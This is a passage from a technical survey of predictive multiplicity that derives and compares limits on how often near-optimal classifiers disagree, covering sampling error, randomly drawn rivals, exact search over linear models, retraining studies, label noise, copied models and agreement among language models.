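| Platt scaling | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| Beta calibration | 1.8% | 9.2% |

Part of the reduction probably comes from using AUC to select the models. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so two models that rank applicants identically have the same AUC even if they place different numbers of them above 0.5. Recalibration puts their scores on the same scale, which removes that kind of disagreement.

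On two small datasets, German Credit with 1,000 cases and another with 1,319, recalibration instead increased both calibration error and disagreement. The original models were already well calibrated, and Cavus suggests that the recalibration methods overfitted because they had only 200 to 264 cases to learn from. For example, a step in an isotonic regression might be fitted to only 40 cases. If their true rate is 55%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 8 points and will fall below 50% roughly a quarter of the time, which reverses the prediction for everyone on that step.

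Sample size may not fully explain this reversal. Cavus does not report it for a third dataset, which has 1,225 cases, and it is still unclear how many cases recalibration needs. The study also measures average disagreement among models with similar AUC, so it does not show whether recalibration lowers the maximum disagreement among models with similar accuracy. Its main lesson for someone calculating D(ε) is that recalibrating on a few hundred cases can make good probabilities worse.

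### Sampling error

Even with exact probabilities, a developer usually estimates F from a sample. Let $\hat F_n(t)$ be the share of n sampled cases with margins of at most t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in the form given by *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate differs from F nowhere by more than

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

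If F is at most $\hat F_n+\Delta$ everywhere, the area under F up to t exceeds the estimated area by at most tΔ. The formula for D(ε) divides this area by t, so

$$D(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \inf_{t>0}\frac{\varepsilon+\int_0^t\hat F_n(s)\,ds}{t}+\Delta.$$

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, Δ is about 4.3 percentage points. Because the guarantee covers every t at once, a developer can search for the best cut-off without having to increase Δ. Δ is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 cases.

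An upper limit on disagreement is wrong only if the sample has too few small margins, so a one-sided version of the inequality is enough. It replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and reduces the allowance for 1,000 cases to 3.9 points. In *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Reeve (2024) traces the inequality to 1956 and its best possible constant to a 1990 proof by Massart, which required δ to be no more than about one half. Reeve removes that restriction and shows that the error is smaller over ranges where F is close to 0 or 1. The smaller error helps when few cases have margins below the cut-off.

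The allowances for sampling error and for errors in the probabilities are added together. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people contains the five groups in the usual proportions, and κ is 0.01. The limit is then 24% plus 4.3 points for sampling error, or 28.3%, at 95% confidence, which is well below 38.8%. A larger sample can reduce only the 4.3 points.

The inequality also assumes that the margins are independent, which requires a model trained on other data. Pooled cross-validation results do not quite meet this requirement, because each person's record helps train the models that score other people. With a dataset of 1,000, a developer who wants a strict guarantee could use a single fold of 200 cases, but this would raise the allowance to 9.6 points.

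## Two rivals compared, the typical rival, and the individual case

D(ε) limits how much a single rival can differ from the baseline. Two rivals can differ from each other by more than D(ε), while a rival picked at random from the Rashomon set usually differs from the baseline by much less. Both results, and the chance that a particular person's prediction changes, follow from the fact that each flipped prediction adds its margin to the rival's expected error.

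### Two rivals

A bank choosing between two near-optimal credit models may never use the baseline, so it needs to know how often the two models can disagree with each other. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) describes discrepancy as the largest number of predictions that could change when switching between models in the Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues instead compare models with the baseline, which gives a lower limit.

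With two labels, rivals that both flip a case give it the same answer. They disagree only where exactly one of them flips. Let g and h be the rivals, $\varphi_g$ and $\varphi_h$ their flip probabilities, and δ(x) the probability that they disagree on a case with features x. Since a disagreement requires at least one flip, δ is at most $\varphi_g+\varphi_h$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[M\delta]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[M\varphi_g]+\mathbb{E}[M\varphi_h]\ \le\ 2\varepsilon.$$

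This is the constraint that defines the maximum disagreement, with 2ε in place of ε. Therefore

$$\Pr(g\ne h)\ \le\ D(2\varepsilon).$$

Two rivals reach this limit if they split the flips that lose the least accuracy, as many as a tolerance of 2ε would allow, so that each rival loses at most ε. They never flip the same case, so they disagree on every case that either of them flips.

In the five-group population, a tolerance of 2% allows each rival 20 extra expected errors, or 40 between them. One rival can reach its limit by flipping the whole 60% group, and the other by flipping the 52% group and 40 people in the 70% group. They then disagree on 240 people, or 24% of the population. The error rates alone would allow disagreement of up to 2R + 2ε, or 40.8%.

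The limit is below 2D(ε), which would be 36%, because the rivals that differ most from the baseline both make the flips that add the least expected error. Each flips the whole 52% group and 80 of the 100 people in the 60% group, so they can disagree with each other on at most 40 people. To disagree on 240, two rivals have to flip different people, and some of those flips add more expected error.

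For evenly spread margins, D(2ε) is 2√ε. At a tolerance of 1%, this is 20%, which is √2 times the maximum disagreement with the baseline, 14.1%. The limit for two rivals is double the limit for a rival and the baseline only if each extra flip adds no more expected error than the first ones, as with the 1,000 applicants who each have an η of 0.7. At a tolerance of 2%, a rival can disagree with the baseline on 5% of those applicants and with another rival on 10%.

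If all the records differ, a developer can divide the flips between the two rivals without tossing coins, by assigning them alternately in order of margin. The accuracy losses may not divide evenly, but the pair falls short of D(2ε) by fewer than two cases. The same proof covers rivals that lose different amounts of accuracy. If one loses 1% and the other 3%, they can disagree on at most D(4%) of cases. The proof also holds for more than two labels, since at least one rival must differ from the baseline wherever the two disagree.

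In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, two models that forecast numbers reach the largest possible gap at one point in time by making opposite errors there, one too high and the other too low, and matching the target everywhere else. Two binary classifiers can't make opposite errors on the same case, because there is only one way to depart from the baseline's answer.

### Drawing a rival at random

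The rivals that reach these limits are unusual. To describe a typical rival, Dai and colleagues treat all labellings within the tolerance as equally likely. A labelling is one complete set of answers for the N records and corresponds to one flip vector.

Drawing labellings blindly and keeping the near-optimal ones would take too long. For the five groups, tossing a fair coin for each of the 1,000 people would add about 316 expected errors, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the tolerance allows only 20. Dai and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one element of the flip vector at a time while holding the others fixed:

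1. Start with the baseline, which has no flips.
2. Go through the records in random order. For each one, check whether flipping it would keep the rival within the tolerance, given its other current flips.
3. If so, toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip it. If not, leave it unflipped.

The coin is fair because both versions of the labelling are in the Rashomon set and must be equally likely. One pass through the data takes time proportional to N. For each dataset and tolerance, Dai and colleagues run 10,000 passes, discard the first 500 and keep every tenth result from the rest, which gives 950 rivals. Labels for people with large margins flip less often, because the rival is less likely to have enough tolerance left to flip them.

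### The chance of a flip

For large populations, a counting argument gives the flip probabilities without any sampling. Suppose a rival flips a fraction q(M) of the cases with margin M. Many different labellings have these same fractions, and for N records their number is roughly

$$e^{N\,\mathbb{E}[H(q(M))]},\qquad H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Because the number of labellings grows exponentially with N, those whose fractions have the highest average entropy eventually outnumber all the others. The typical rival therefore maximises E[H(q)] subject to E[Mq] ≤ ε. Let λ be the price of lost accuracy in this problem. At the maximum, the entropy gained from slightly more flips equals their price at every margin:

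$$\ln\frac{1-q}{q}=\lambda M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q(M)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda M}}.$$

λ is set so that the flips increase the expected error rate by exactly ε. This requires ε to be less than half the average margin. Above that, the tolerance no longer matters and every flip probability is 50%.

Dai and colleagues prove the same formula in a different way, writing C for λ. Suppose one person's margin equals the sum of two others'. Flipping that person adds as much error as flipping the other two, so swapping one choice for the other never moves a labelling into or out of the Rashomon set. Both choices are therefore equally common. In a large population, flips of different people are nearly independent, so the log-odds of a flip must be proportional to the margin. Their proof assumes that margins vary continuously between 0 and 1. The entropy argument also works for populations with many tied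 margins, such as the five groups, as long as the classifier can treat each person separately.

For the five groups at a tolerance of 2%, λ is about 5.4.

| Group | Margin | Chance of a flip | Typical flips | Cost | Flips by the rival that disagrees most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 45% | 45 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25% | 25 | 5.1 | 80 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 10% | 21 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.3% | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
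| 98% | 0.96 | 0.6% | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The typical rival disagrees with the baseline on about 97 people, or 9.7%, compared with 18% for the rival that disagrees most. Both add 20 expected errors, but 13 of the typical rival's come from flipped predictions in the three most confident groups.

For evenly spread margins, Dai and colleagues find that λ is close to π/√(12ε) when ε is small. At a tolerance of 1% it is 9.06, and the average flip probability is

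$$\int_0^1\frac{dM}{1+e^{\lambda M}}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}\ \approx\ 7.6\%.$$

The maximum is 14.1%, so the typical rival disagrees with the baseline a little over half as often as the tolerance permits. The ratio is almost the same at any smaller tolerance, because both rates shrink with the square root of ε.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the maximum. In a population of 1,000 with evenly spread margins, the number of flips in a typical rival has a mean of about 76 and a standard deviation of about 5, while the maximum is 141. A developer who drew 950 rivals and reported the largest disagreement among them would badly underestimate D(ε).

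Two typical rivals disagree with each other more often than either does with the baseline. If each disagrees with the baseline on a case with probability q, and they are drawn independently, they disagree with each other on that case with probability 2q(1 − q), which is larger than q whenever q is below one half. Their average disagreement is 11.0% for evenly spread margins at a tolerance of 1%, and 13.6% for the five groups at 2%. The maximum disagreement between two rivals is 20% in the first example and 24% in the second.

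On real data, Dai and colleagues report that the average flip probability at a tolerance of 2% is 12% for German Credit, 7% for Adult and 5% for Heritage Health. But a person with a given η is much less likely to be flipped in German Credit than in the other two datasets, probably because German Credit has the smallest average margin of the three, 0.50. When more people have small margins, their flips use up more of the tolerance, which raises λ and leaves less for everyone else.

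### Why typical rivals use the whole tolerance

The same calculation gives the size of the Rashomon set. Raising ε slightly increases the highest attainable entropy at the rate λ, so the number of near-optimal labellings grows like $B^N$, where

$$\ln B(\varepsilon)=\int_0^{\varepsilon}\lambda(x)\,dx.$$

B is 1 at zero tolerance, if there are no exact ties, and rises to 2 when the set contains almost every labelling. For the 1,000 people in German Credit, Dai and colleagues calculate that raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 2% increases B from 1.16 to 1.32. This 0.16 increase in B means the number of labellings in the set grows from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹.

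The set grows so quickly with ε that almost all of its members have close to the lowest accuracy the tolerance allows. With 1,000 people, evenly spread margins and a tolerance of 1%, only about one near-optimal labelling in 100 leaves 5% or more of the tolerance unused. With 10,000 people, only about one in 10²⁰ does. Dai and colleagues prove that the set's average accuracy converges to the baseline's accuracy minus ε as N grows. In their samples from all three datasets, the rivals used nearly the whole tolerance. A company that sets a generous tolerance and then picks at random from the unrestricted set should expect accuracy to fall by about the full tolerance.

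### When everyone is ambiguous

Ambiguity, the share of cases that at least one rival flips, is largely uninformative when the model class is unrestricted. If all N records differ, a rival can flip one person's prediction and no others, which raises the expected error rate by M/N, at most 1/N. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.1%, ambiguity is therefore 100%, because for each person some near-optimal rival flips the prediction, even if the outcome is certain. With a million people, a tolerance of one in a million is enough to make ambiguity 100%.

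Ambiguity becomes informative again when rivals cannot single people out. If everyone in each of the five groups has the same record, a deterministic rival can flip either the 52% group or the 60% group at a tolerance of 2%, so ambiguity is 20%. A linear classifier is similarly restricted, because moving its boundary to flip one person usually flips others nearby. The 44% ambiguity that Marx and colleagues found in criminal-justice records is specific to linear classifiers on those data, and a sufficiently flexible class would have brought it close to 100%.

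Researchers sometimes estimate ambiguity from a sample of models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define an empirical version, which counts the cases that receive conflicting predictions from a set of trained models. This count depends on the size of the set. For evenly spread margins and a tolerance of 1%, about 31% of cases would be flipped by at least one of 10 independently drawn typical rivals. The figure is 57% for 100 rivals and 81% for 1,000.

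Flip probabilities do not have this problem. At the same tolerance, a person with a margin of 0.1 has a 29% chance of being flipped, compared with 1.1% at a margin of 0.5 and 0.03% at a margin of 0.9. All three people are ambiguous, but the first is about a thousand times as likely to be flipped as the last. Discrepancy also remains informative, because all of a single rival's flips count together against the tolerance.

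A flip probability still depends on how the developer picks the rival. In German Credit, a rival can give men and women equal rates of positive predictions at a tolerance of 0.4%. Dai and colleagues found that typical rivals at that tolerance flip the predictions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men, while the rival that equalizes the rates flips them for 11.6% of women, the smaller group, and 3.3% of men.

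### What equal weighting assumes

Giving every labelling the same weight takes no account of how a model would produce it. Two applicants with almost identical records flip independently of each other, even though most trained models would treat them alike. In effect, the typical rival is a randomised classifier. It predicts label 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(2\eta-1)}},$$

which replaces the sharp threshold at η = 0.5 with a gradual one. Dai and colleagues point out that a company could build such a classifier on purpose. Ordinary training has no reason to produce one.

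A simple model also cannot produce most labellings. A linear classifier with two numerical features can label 1,000 records in at most about a million ways, while German Credit has 6 × 10¹¹⁹ near-optimal labellings. Even a model class that can represent every labelling would not produce them all equally often, because training algorithms are biased towards some solutions.

Dai and colleagues tested this by training 1,000 logistic regressions at each tolerance, varying the strength of the penalty on large weights, the fitting algorithm and the number of cross-validation folds. On average, the models within the tolerance used only about 40% of it for German Credit, 15% for Adult and 2% for Heritage Health. Under equal weighting, they would have used nearly all of it.

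Equal weighting can also misstate how much two trained models disagree. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) distinguishes the average disagreement between distinct labellings from the average disagreement between models. The two averages are equal if models produce every labelling equally often, but can otherwise differ greatly. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training runs produce the same labelling and the other ten each produce a different one. About 98% of randomly chosen pairs of runs then agree on every case, however much the 11 labellings differ.

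Models can instead be weighted by how often training produces them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses the distribution of models that a training algorithm generates from equally sized subsets of the data. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* takes the average of such a distribution as its baseline and studies how closely small ensembles, which combine several models' predictions, match it. Under equal weighting, a large enough ensemble would recover the Bayes-optimal answer wherever the margin is positive, because every flip probability there is below one half, so most models would give that answer. This isn't guaranteed for trained models, because they can share the same mistake.

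Equal weighting does get the general pattern right. On credit data, Cavus found almost no disagreement on cases where the competing models' average confidence was above 90%. Near the threshold, between 50% and 80% of the models disagreed with the best one. The upper part of that range is higher than equal weighting would predict on average, even if the best model were itself a typical rival. This could happen if the other models tend to make the same prediction and the best one makes a different one.

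## How much trained models disagree in practice

In studies that allow a comparison, trained classifiers disagree about a tenth to a half as often as their error rates alone would permit. The figure depends heavily on how researchers look for disagreement. On one set of criminal-justice records, a search designed to find disagreement found more than twice as much as there was among 1,100 ordinary models.

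### Exact search over linear classifiers

Marx and colleagues looked for the most discrepant rival directly, using integer programming. This method finds the best solution to a problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns here are the rival's weights and, for each training case, a variable $a_i$ that is 1 if the rival agrees with the baseline and 0 if it flips the prediction. The solver makes the number of agreements as small as possible, subject to

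$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,h_0(x_i)\,(1-a_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

where $y_i$ is the true label and both labels and predictions are written as +1 and −1. A flip adds 1 to the sum if the baseline was right about that case and subtracts 1 if it was wrong, so the left side is the rival's extra error rate. Other constraints tie each $a_i$ to the rival's weights, so the solver can flip only sets of cases that some linear classifier would flip.

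The solver divides the possible rivals into branches and discards a branch once it can prove that nothing in it beats the best rival found so far. The answer is exact if the solver finishes, and if it runs out of time, it still gives a lower and an upper limit on the discrepancy. Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours per dataset to find the discrepancy at every tolerance. To measure ambiguity, they fitted the most accurate linear classifier that flips each person's prediction, one classifier per person, and counted how many of these classifiers were within the tolerance.

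The study used eight datasets of US criminal-justice records, with 5,380 to 114,522 cases and 18 to 22 features. The discrepancy of 17% and ambiguity of 44% at a tolerance of 1% come from the smallest dataset, the COMPAS records published by the news organisation ProPublica, where the task is to predict whether someone will be rearrested. The baseline's error rate there is 32.7%, so the limit on discrepancy calculated from error rates is 66.4%, about four times the actual discrepancy. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%, and the limits on discrepancy calculated from error rates ranged from 63% to 76%.

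The models also disagreed on new cases. Marx and colleagues held back a fifth of the COMPAS records for testing. On those records, the most discrepant rival model gave 15.1% of people a different prediction from the baseline. Its error rate was 34.5%, compared with 33.4% for the baseline.

The limit based on margins may be much closer to the measured discrepancy. Marx and colleagues do not report margins, but if their baseline were Bayes-optimal, the average margin would be 2 × 67.3% − 1, or 0.346. Margins spread evenly from 0 to 0.692 have this average, and would give

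$$D(1\%)=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.692}}\approx 17.0\%.$$

This nearly equals the discrepancy they found, partly by luck. D(1%) would be only 2.9% if every margin were 0.346, and it would exceed 17% if more people had probabilities very close to 50%. Still, a rival whose disagreement looks far from the limit based on error rates could be close to the real maximum.

### Why retraining finds less

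Exact search is practical for linear classifiers but not for large neural networks. Researchers usually train many models instead, keep those within the tolerance, and report the largest disagreement among them. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that this underestimates multiplicity, because the largest disagreement in a sample of the Rashomon set cannot exceed the largest in the whole set. So when two searches use the same tolerance, the one that finds more disagreement gives the better estimate.

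Marx and colleagues measured the shortfall on the COMPAS records by fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights. They used the one with the lowest cross-validated error as the baseline. This pool gave a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%, compared with 17% and 44% from the exact search. Both methods used linear classifiers, since a logistic regression with a fixed threshold is one. But the regressions were all fitted to match the labels rather than to contradict the baseline, and changing the penalties explores only a small part of the class.

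The estimate is a valid lower limit only if every model in the sample is within the tolerance. A developer who measures accuracy on a few hundred cases will include some models that are too inaccurate. Marx and colleagues warn that selecting models by training loss instead of accuracy can make the estimate too high or too low.

Another way to search neural networks is to adjust a trained network's weights so that its scores for a chosen case move towards another label while the overall loss stays within the tolerance. This is also slow, because it requires repeated training. A faster method is dropout, which switches off random parts of a trained network to give slightly different models with no further training. In the 2024 paper's experiments, dropout was 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives. The developer has to choose the dropout rate p carefully, because switching off too much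 produces models outside the Rashomon set. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, the paper proves that removing each weight with probability p adds an expected loss proportional to p(1 − p), compared with multiplying every weight by 1 − p.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

The disagreement rate of two equally accurate models can range from zero to twice their error rate. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that pairs of models trained on separate data disagreed about as often as each was wrong, which is near the middle of that range. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for neural networks trained on the same data with different random choices. The table gives their averages for 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 examples to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten categories.

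| What differs between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement | Gap | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 points | 10.1 points |

They explain the match by the calibration of the whole ensemble of runs, not of a single model. With two labels, let q be the share of runs that predict label 1 for a case. The ensemble is calibrated if, among cases with a given q, a share q have label 1. Two independent runs disagree on such a case with probability 2q(1 − q). A run is wrong with probability 1 − q on the cases that have label 1, which are a share q of the total, and with probability q on the rest. Its expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also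 2q(1 − q). Since expected disagreement equals expected error at every value of q, the two are also equal overall.

If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, shown in the last column of the table. The observed gaps were about a third of that bound or less. The proof covers any number of labels and any training method, but it doesn't explain why the ensembles were close to calibrated.

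The equality cannot hold for classifiers that are all very close to Bayes-optimal when outcomes are noisy. For the 1,000 applicants who each have an η of 0.7, a good training method predicts repayment in every run, so its error rate is 30% and its disagreement is zero. The ensemble is unanimous but right only 70% of the time, so it is not calibrated. In the five-group population, two rivals at a tolerance of 1% can disagree on at most D(2%), or 18%, while each has an error rate of at least 18.4%.

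An ensemble can be perfectly calibrated there if its members are less accurate. Suppose each run labels each person by a separate coin toss that gives label 1 with probability η. The expected error rate is then 24.8%, which is 6.4 points worse than the baseline, and two runs are expected to disagree on 24.8% of people. Based on the margins, two classifiers with that accuracy could disagree on at most 42.9% of people. The bound based on the error rates alone is 49.5%.

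The equality is more likely to hold for images, because the label of a clear photograph is hardly random. Most errors come from imperfect learning, and a different training run can correct them.

Jiang and colleagues proposed using disagreement to estimate the error rate without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced their work and showed that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which limits this use. On unfamiliar data, where runs disagree most, a developer would need labels to check the calibration, and could use those labels to measure the error rate directly.

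The molecule and material classifiers that Prastalo and Jablonka tested in 2026 are another exception. On their nine datasets, disagreement was only 52% to 78% of the average error rate, so using it as an estimate would have considerably understated the networks' error rate.

### Training the same network 60,000 times

A network's measured accuracy varies when it is trained repeatedly, which raises the question of whether some runs are really better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. At the longest training length, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

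Nearly all of this variation came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the variance of accuracy over the whole population of pictures is about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. A tolerance of 0.1 points below the average would therefore admit almost every run.

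The runs still disagree on many pictures. If a share $e_i$ of runs get picture i wrong, and errors on different pictures are independent across runs, the variance of test accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(1-e_i).$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The same sum gives a minimum disagreement rate, because two independent runs must disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on picture i with probability $2e_i(1-e_i)$. Multiplying the predicted variance by 2n gives the average of this probability over all pictures, so two runs disagree on at least 4.2% of pictures, and on more if they sometimes choose different wrong categories. The upper bound from their error rates is about 11.2%.

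Independence also helps explain why retraining is a poor way to find the largest disagreement. If errors on different pictures are independent, the number of test pictures on which exactly one of two runs is right averages 420, with a standard deviation of at most about 20. A pair with twice as many would be about 20 standard deviations above the average. To bring the disagreement near its upper limit, a second classifier would need to make a particular combination of errors, and changing the random seed does not favor that combination.

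Jordan also checked independence between individual pictures. For one pair, 36.2% of runs classified the first picture correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would be expected to classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five had an observed rate more than two percentage points from the rate expected under independence.

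The finding does not cover all training. After only four passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, against 0.22 under independence, so some runs really were better than others. Runs also really differed in quality when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, and when Jordan adapted BERT-Large, a 2018 language model known for unstable results, to a new task. In those cases, a developer could gain real accuracy by training several times and keeping the best run.

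### Label noise

Noise in the labels allows more disagreement. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* studies the simplest kind, in which each label is reversed with the same probability ρ (rho), below one half. A classifier with an error rate of R on the clean labels has an error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R on the noisy ones. The noise therefore shrinks the differences between classifiers' error rates by the factor 1 − 2ρ, which can bring more classifiers into the Rashomon set.

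Every margin shrinks by the same factor, which gives the effect on the maximum disagreement exactly:

$$D_{\text{noisy}}(\varepsilon)=D\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\rho}\right).$$

Reversing 10% of labels has the same effect on the maximum disagreement as multiplying the tolerance by 1.25. With evenly spread margins and a tolerance of 1%, this raises the maximum from 14.1% to 15.8%. Reversing 25% of labels has the same effect as doubling the tolerance, which raises the maximum to 20%.

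The 2023 paper measures something different, the average disagreement between distinct labellings in the Rashomon set, which it calls pattern diversity. It argues that pattern diversity tends to rise with label noise. The formula that Madani, Pennock and Flake used for independent training runs gives an upper limit here too. If the average error rate in the set is at most R + ε, and that is below one half, two labellings drawn at random disagree on average on at most

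$$2(R+\varepsilon)(1-R-\varepsilon)$$

of the cases. Noise raises R and therefore raises this limit. With evenly spread margins and a tolerance of 1%, the limit is 38.5% without added noise and 42.8% when 10% of labels are reversed. It is a loose limit. Typical rivals in the first of these populations disagree with each other on only 11.0% of cases. A higher limit also doesn't prove that actual diversity has risen, especially in a restricted model class.

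The paper also proves a bound on overfitting. The result of a single prediction, right or wrong, has variance R(1 − R), so noise that raises the error rate towards 50% also raises this variance. For example, reversing 20% of labels takes a classifier's error rate from 10% to 26%, and the variance from 0.09 to about 0.19. Let σ² be the largest such variance among the near-optimal classifiers and N the number of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, a near-optimal classifier's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most

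$$\frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}}.$$

A developer cannot calculate this, because σ² and N refer to the whole population, but it is a reason to expect more overfitting on noisy data. In experiments with decision trees on four datasets, the gap between training and test error grew as the researchers added noise, and cross-validation then favoured shallower trees.

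On 19 datasets, the paper found that near-optimal models made up a larger share of simpler model classes. The near-optimal models in a simpler class don't necessarily disagree more, because a shallow tree can divide up the cases in only a few ways. A developer who switches to a simpler class could therefore end up with a larger share of near-optimal models and a smaller discrepancy.

Real label noise is also rarely uniform. Noise that depends on the features can shrink some margins much more than others, and the formula for $D_{\text{noisy}}$ then no longer applies. The paper extends the result on variance to this kind of noise, and it cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

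### Copies of a deployed model

Someone who can send queries to a company's model can train a copy from its outputs. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) studied how much such copies can differ from one another. For each task, they trained a target model, copied it by two methods, and used dropout at rates from 1% to 10% to generate variations of the copy. They sampled 5,000 variations at each rate for census data and medical images, and 500 for text.

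On the census task of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the discrepancy was 8–10% at dropout rates of up to 3%. It was 4–5% for predicting employment and close to zero for predicting whether someone had moved. Baltz and colleagues give no numerical tolerance for accuracy, so these figures cannot be compared directly with 2R + ε.

The bound can also be calculated from fidelity, the share of cases on which a copy gives the same answer as the target. If we treat the target's answers as the labels, a copy's error rate is one minus its fidelity, and the bound from error rates applies unchanged. In detecting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays, the copies had a fidelity of about 96%, so two of them could disagree on at most about 8% of images. The largest disagreement Baltz and colleagues found was just under 4.4%, a little over half the limit.

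Ambiguity on the same X-rays rose from about 30% at the lowest dropout rate to over 70% at the highest. No single variation changed more than 4.4% of the answers, so reaching that total took at least 17 variations that changed largely different images. Similarly, copies of a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news agreed with the target on 92% to 94% of cases, but ambiguity reached 87% with one of the two copying methods. Sampling more models would probably raise these ambiguities.

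Dropout produces only models close to a single copy, and each copy had the same architecture as its target. Baltz and colleagues therefore consider their figures conservative.

### Forecasts over time

Forecasts of quantities such as prices need different bounds, because two models' forecasts can differ by any amount. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* tested how close trained models come to its bounds. It trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets, with ten random seeds and several settings each, and kept the models whose average error on validation data was within 5% of the best. It then took the two forecasts from the same starting point that differed most.

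On average across the datasets, the gap between these forecasts was 0.4% of its limit. The two forecasts moved in opposite directions at 97% of time steps (the limit is 100%), and the difference in their timing reached its limit on every dataset.

Disagreements between trained models are far smaller than the upper limit because two models reach it only if all their error falls on the same forecast, in opposite directions. If each model has an average error of 1 over 1,000 forecasts, they could differ by 2,000 on that forecast, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce this pattern.

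The predicted direction is much easier to change. If two models both expect almost no change in a price, a tiny difference between them can lead one to predict a rise and the other a fall. These forecasts resemble cases with small margins, where a classifier can change its answer with little loss in performance. In one forecast of Bitcoin's price a week ahead, 75 of the 173 near-optimal models predicted a rise and the other 98 predicted a fall.

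These results are more like ambiguity than discrepancy because they use the worst starting point, so a different pair of models can produce the disagreement each time. When the study kept one pair for all starting points, the most different pair moved in opposite directions at 57% of steps on average.

### Agreement among language models

Researchers who study language models often ask instead whether the models agree too much. Several studies, including Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if models answered independently. Jo, Garg and Raghavan's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can depend on what "independently" means.

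The simplest version uses only accuracy. If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions. Suppose instead that both models always get half the questions right because they are easy, and each has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. The models are still 80% accurate and answer each question independently, but exactly one is right on only 24% of questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would expect 32% and conclude that the models agree too much.

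Jo and colleagues account for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability $\theta_j$ and each question an easiness $d_i$ and a sensitivity to ability $a_i$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They applied this to 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and to 451 mostly open-weight models on 11,994 harder ones. Compared with two earlier methods that did not model difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially. For some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

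This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how difficult each question is from the same models. If all of them miss a question for a shared reason, such as similar training data, the method may label the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, but they looked correlated once models from other companies were added. Similarly, 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) predicting income from census data seemed unrelated until other kinds of model were added.

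Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can make any pattern of agreement look independent. Researchers therefore have to decide which causes of agreement count as ordinary, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices. Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared behaviour in the larger collection is real, because its models cluster more by developer and model family than by subject strengths. They could not tell whether the smaller collection also has real shared behaviour.

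A disagreement rate does not depend on these choices. In the example, exactly one model is right on 24% of questions whether or not a researcher adjusts for difficulty, and the upper limit from error rates is 40%. The adjustment changes only how the researcher explains the gap between 24% and 40%.

### What keeps trained models below the limits

The table compares the main results for classifiers with the limit from error rates. The enzyme result is from Prastalo and Jablonka.

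| Models and task | Pairs compared | Disagreement | Limit from error rates | Share of limit |
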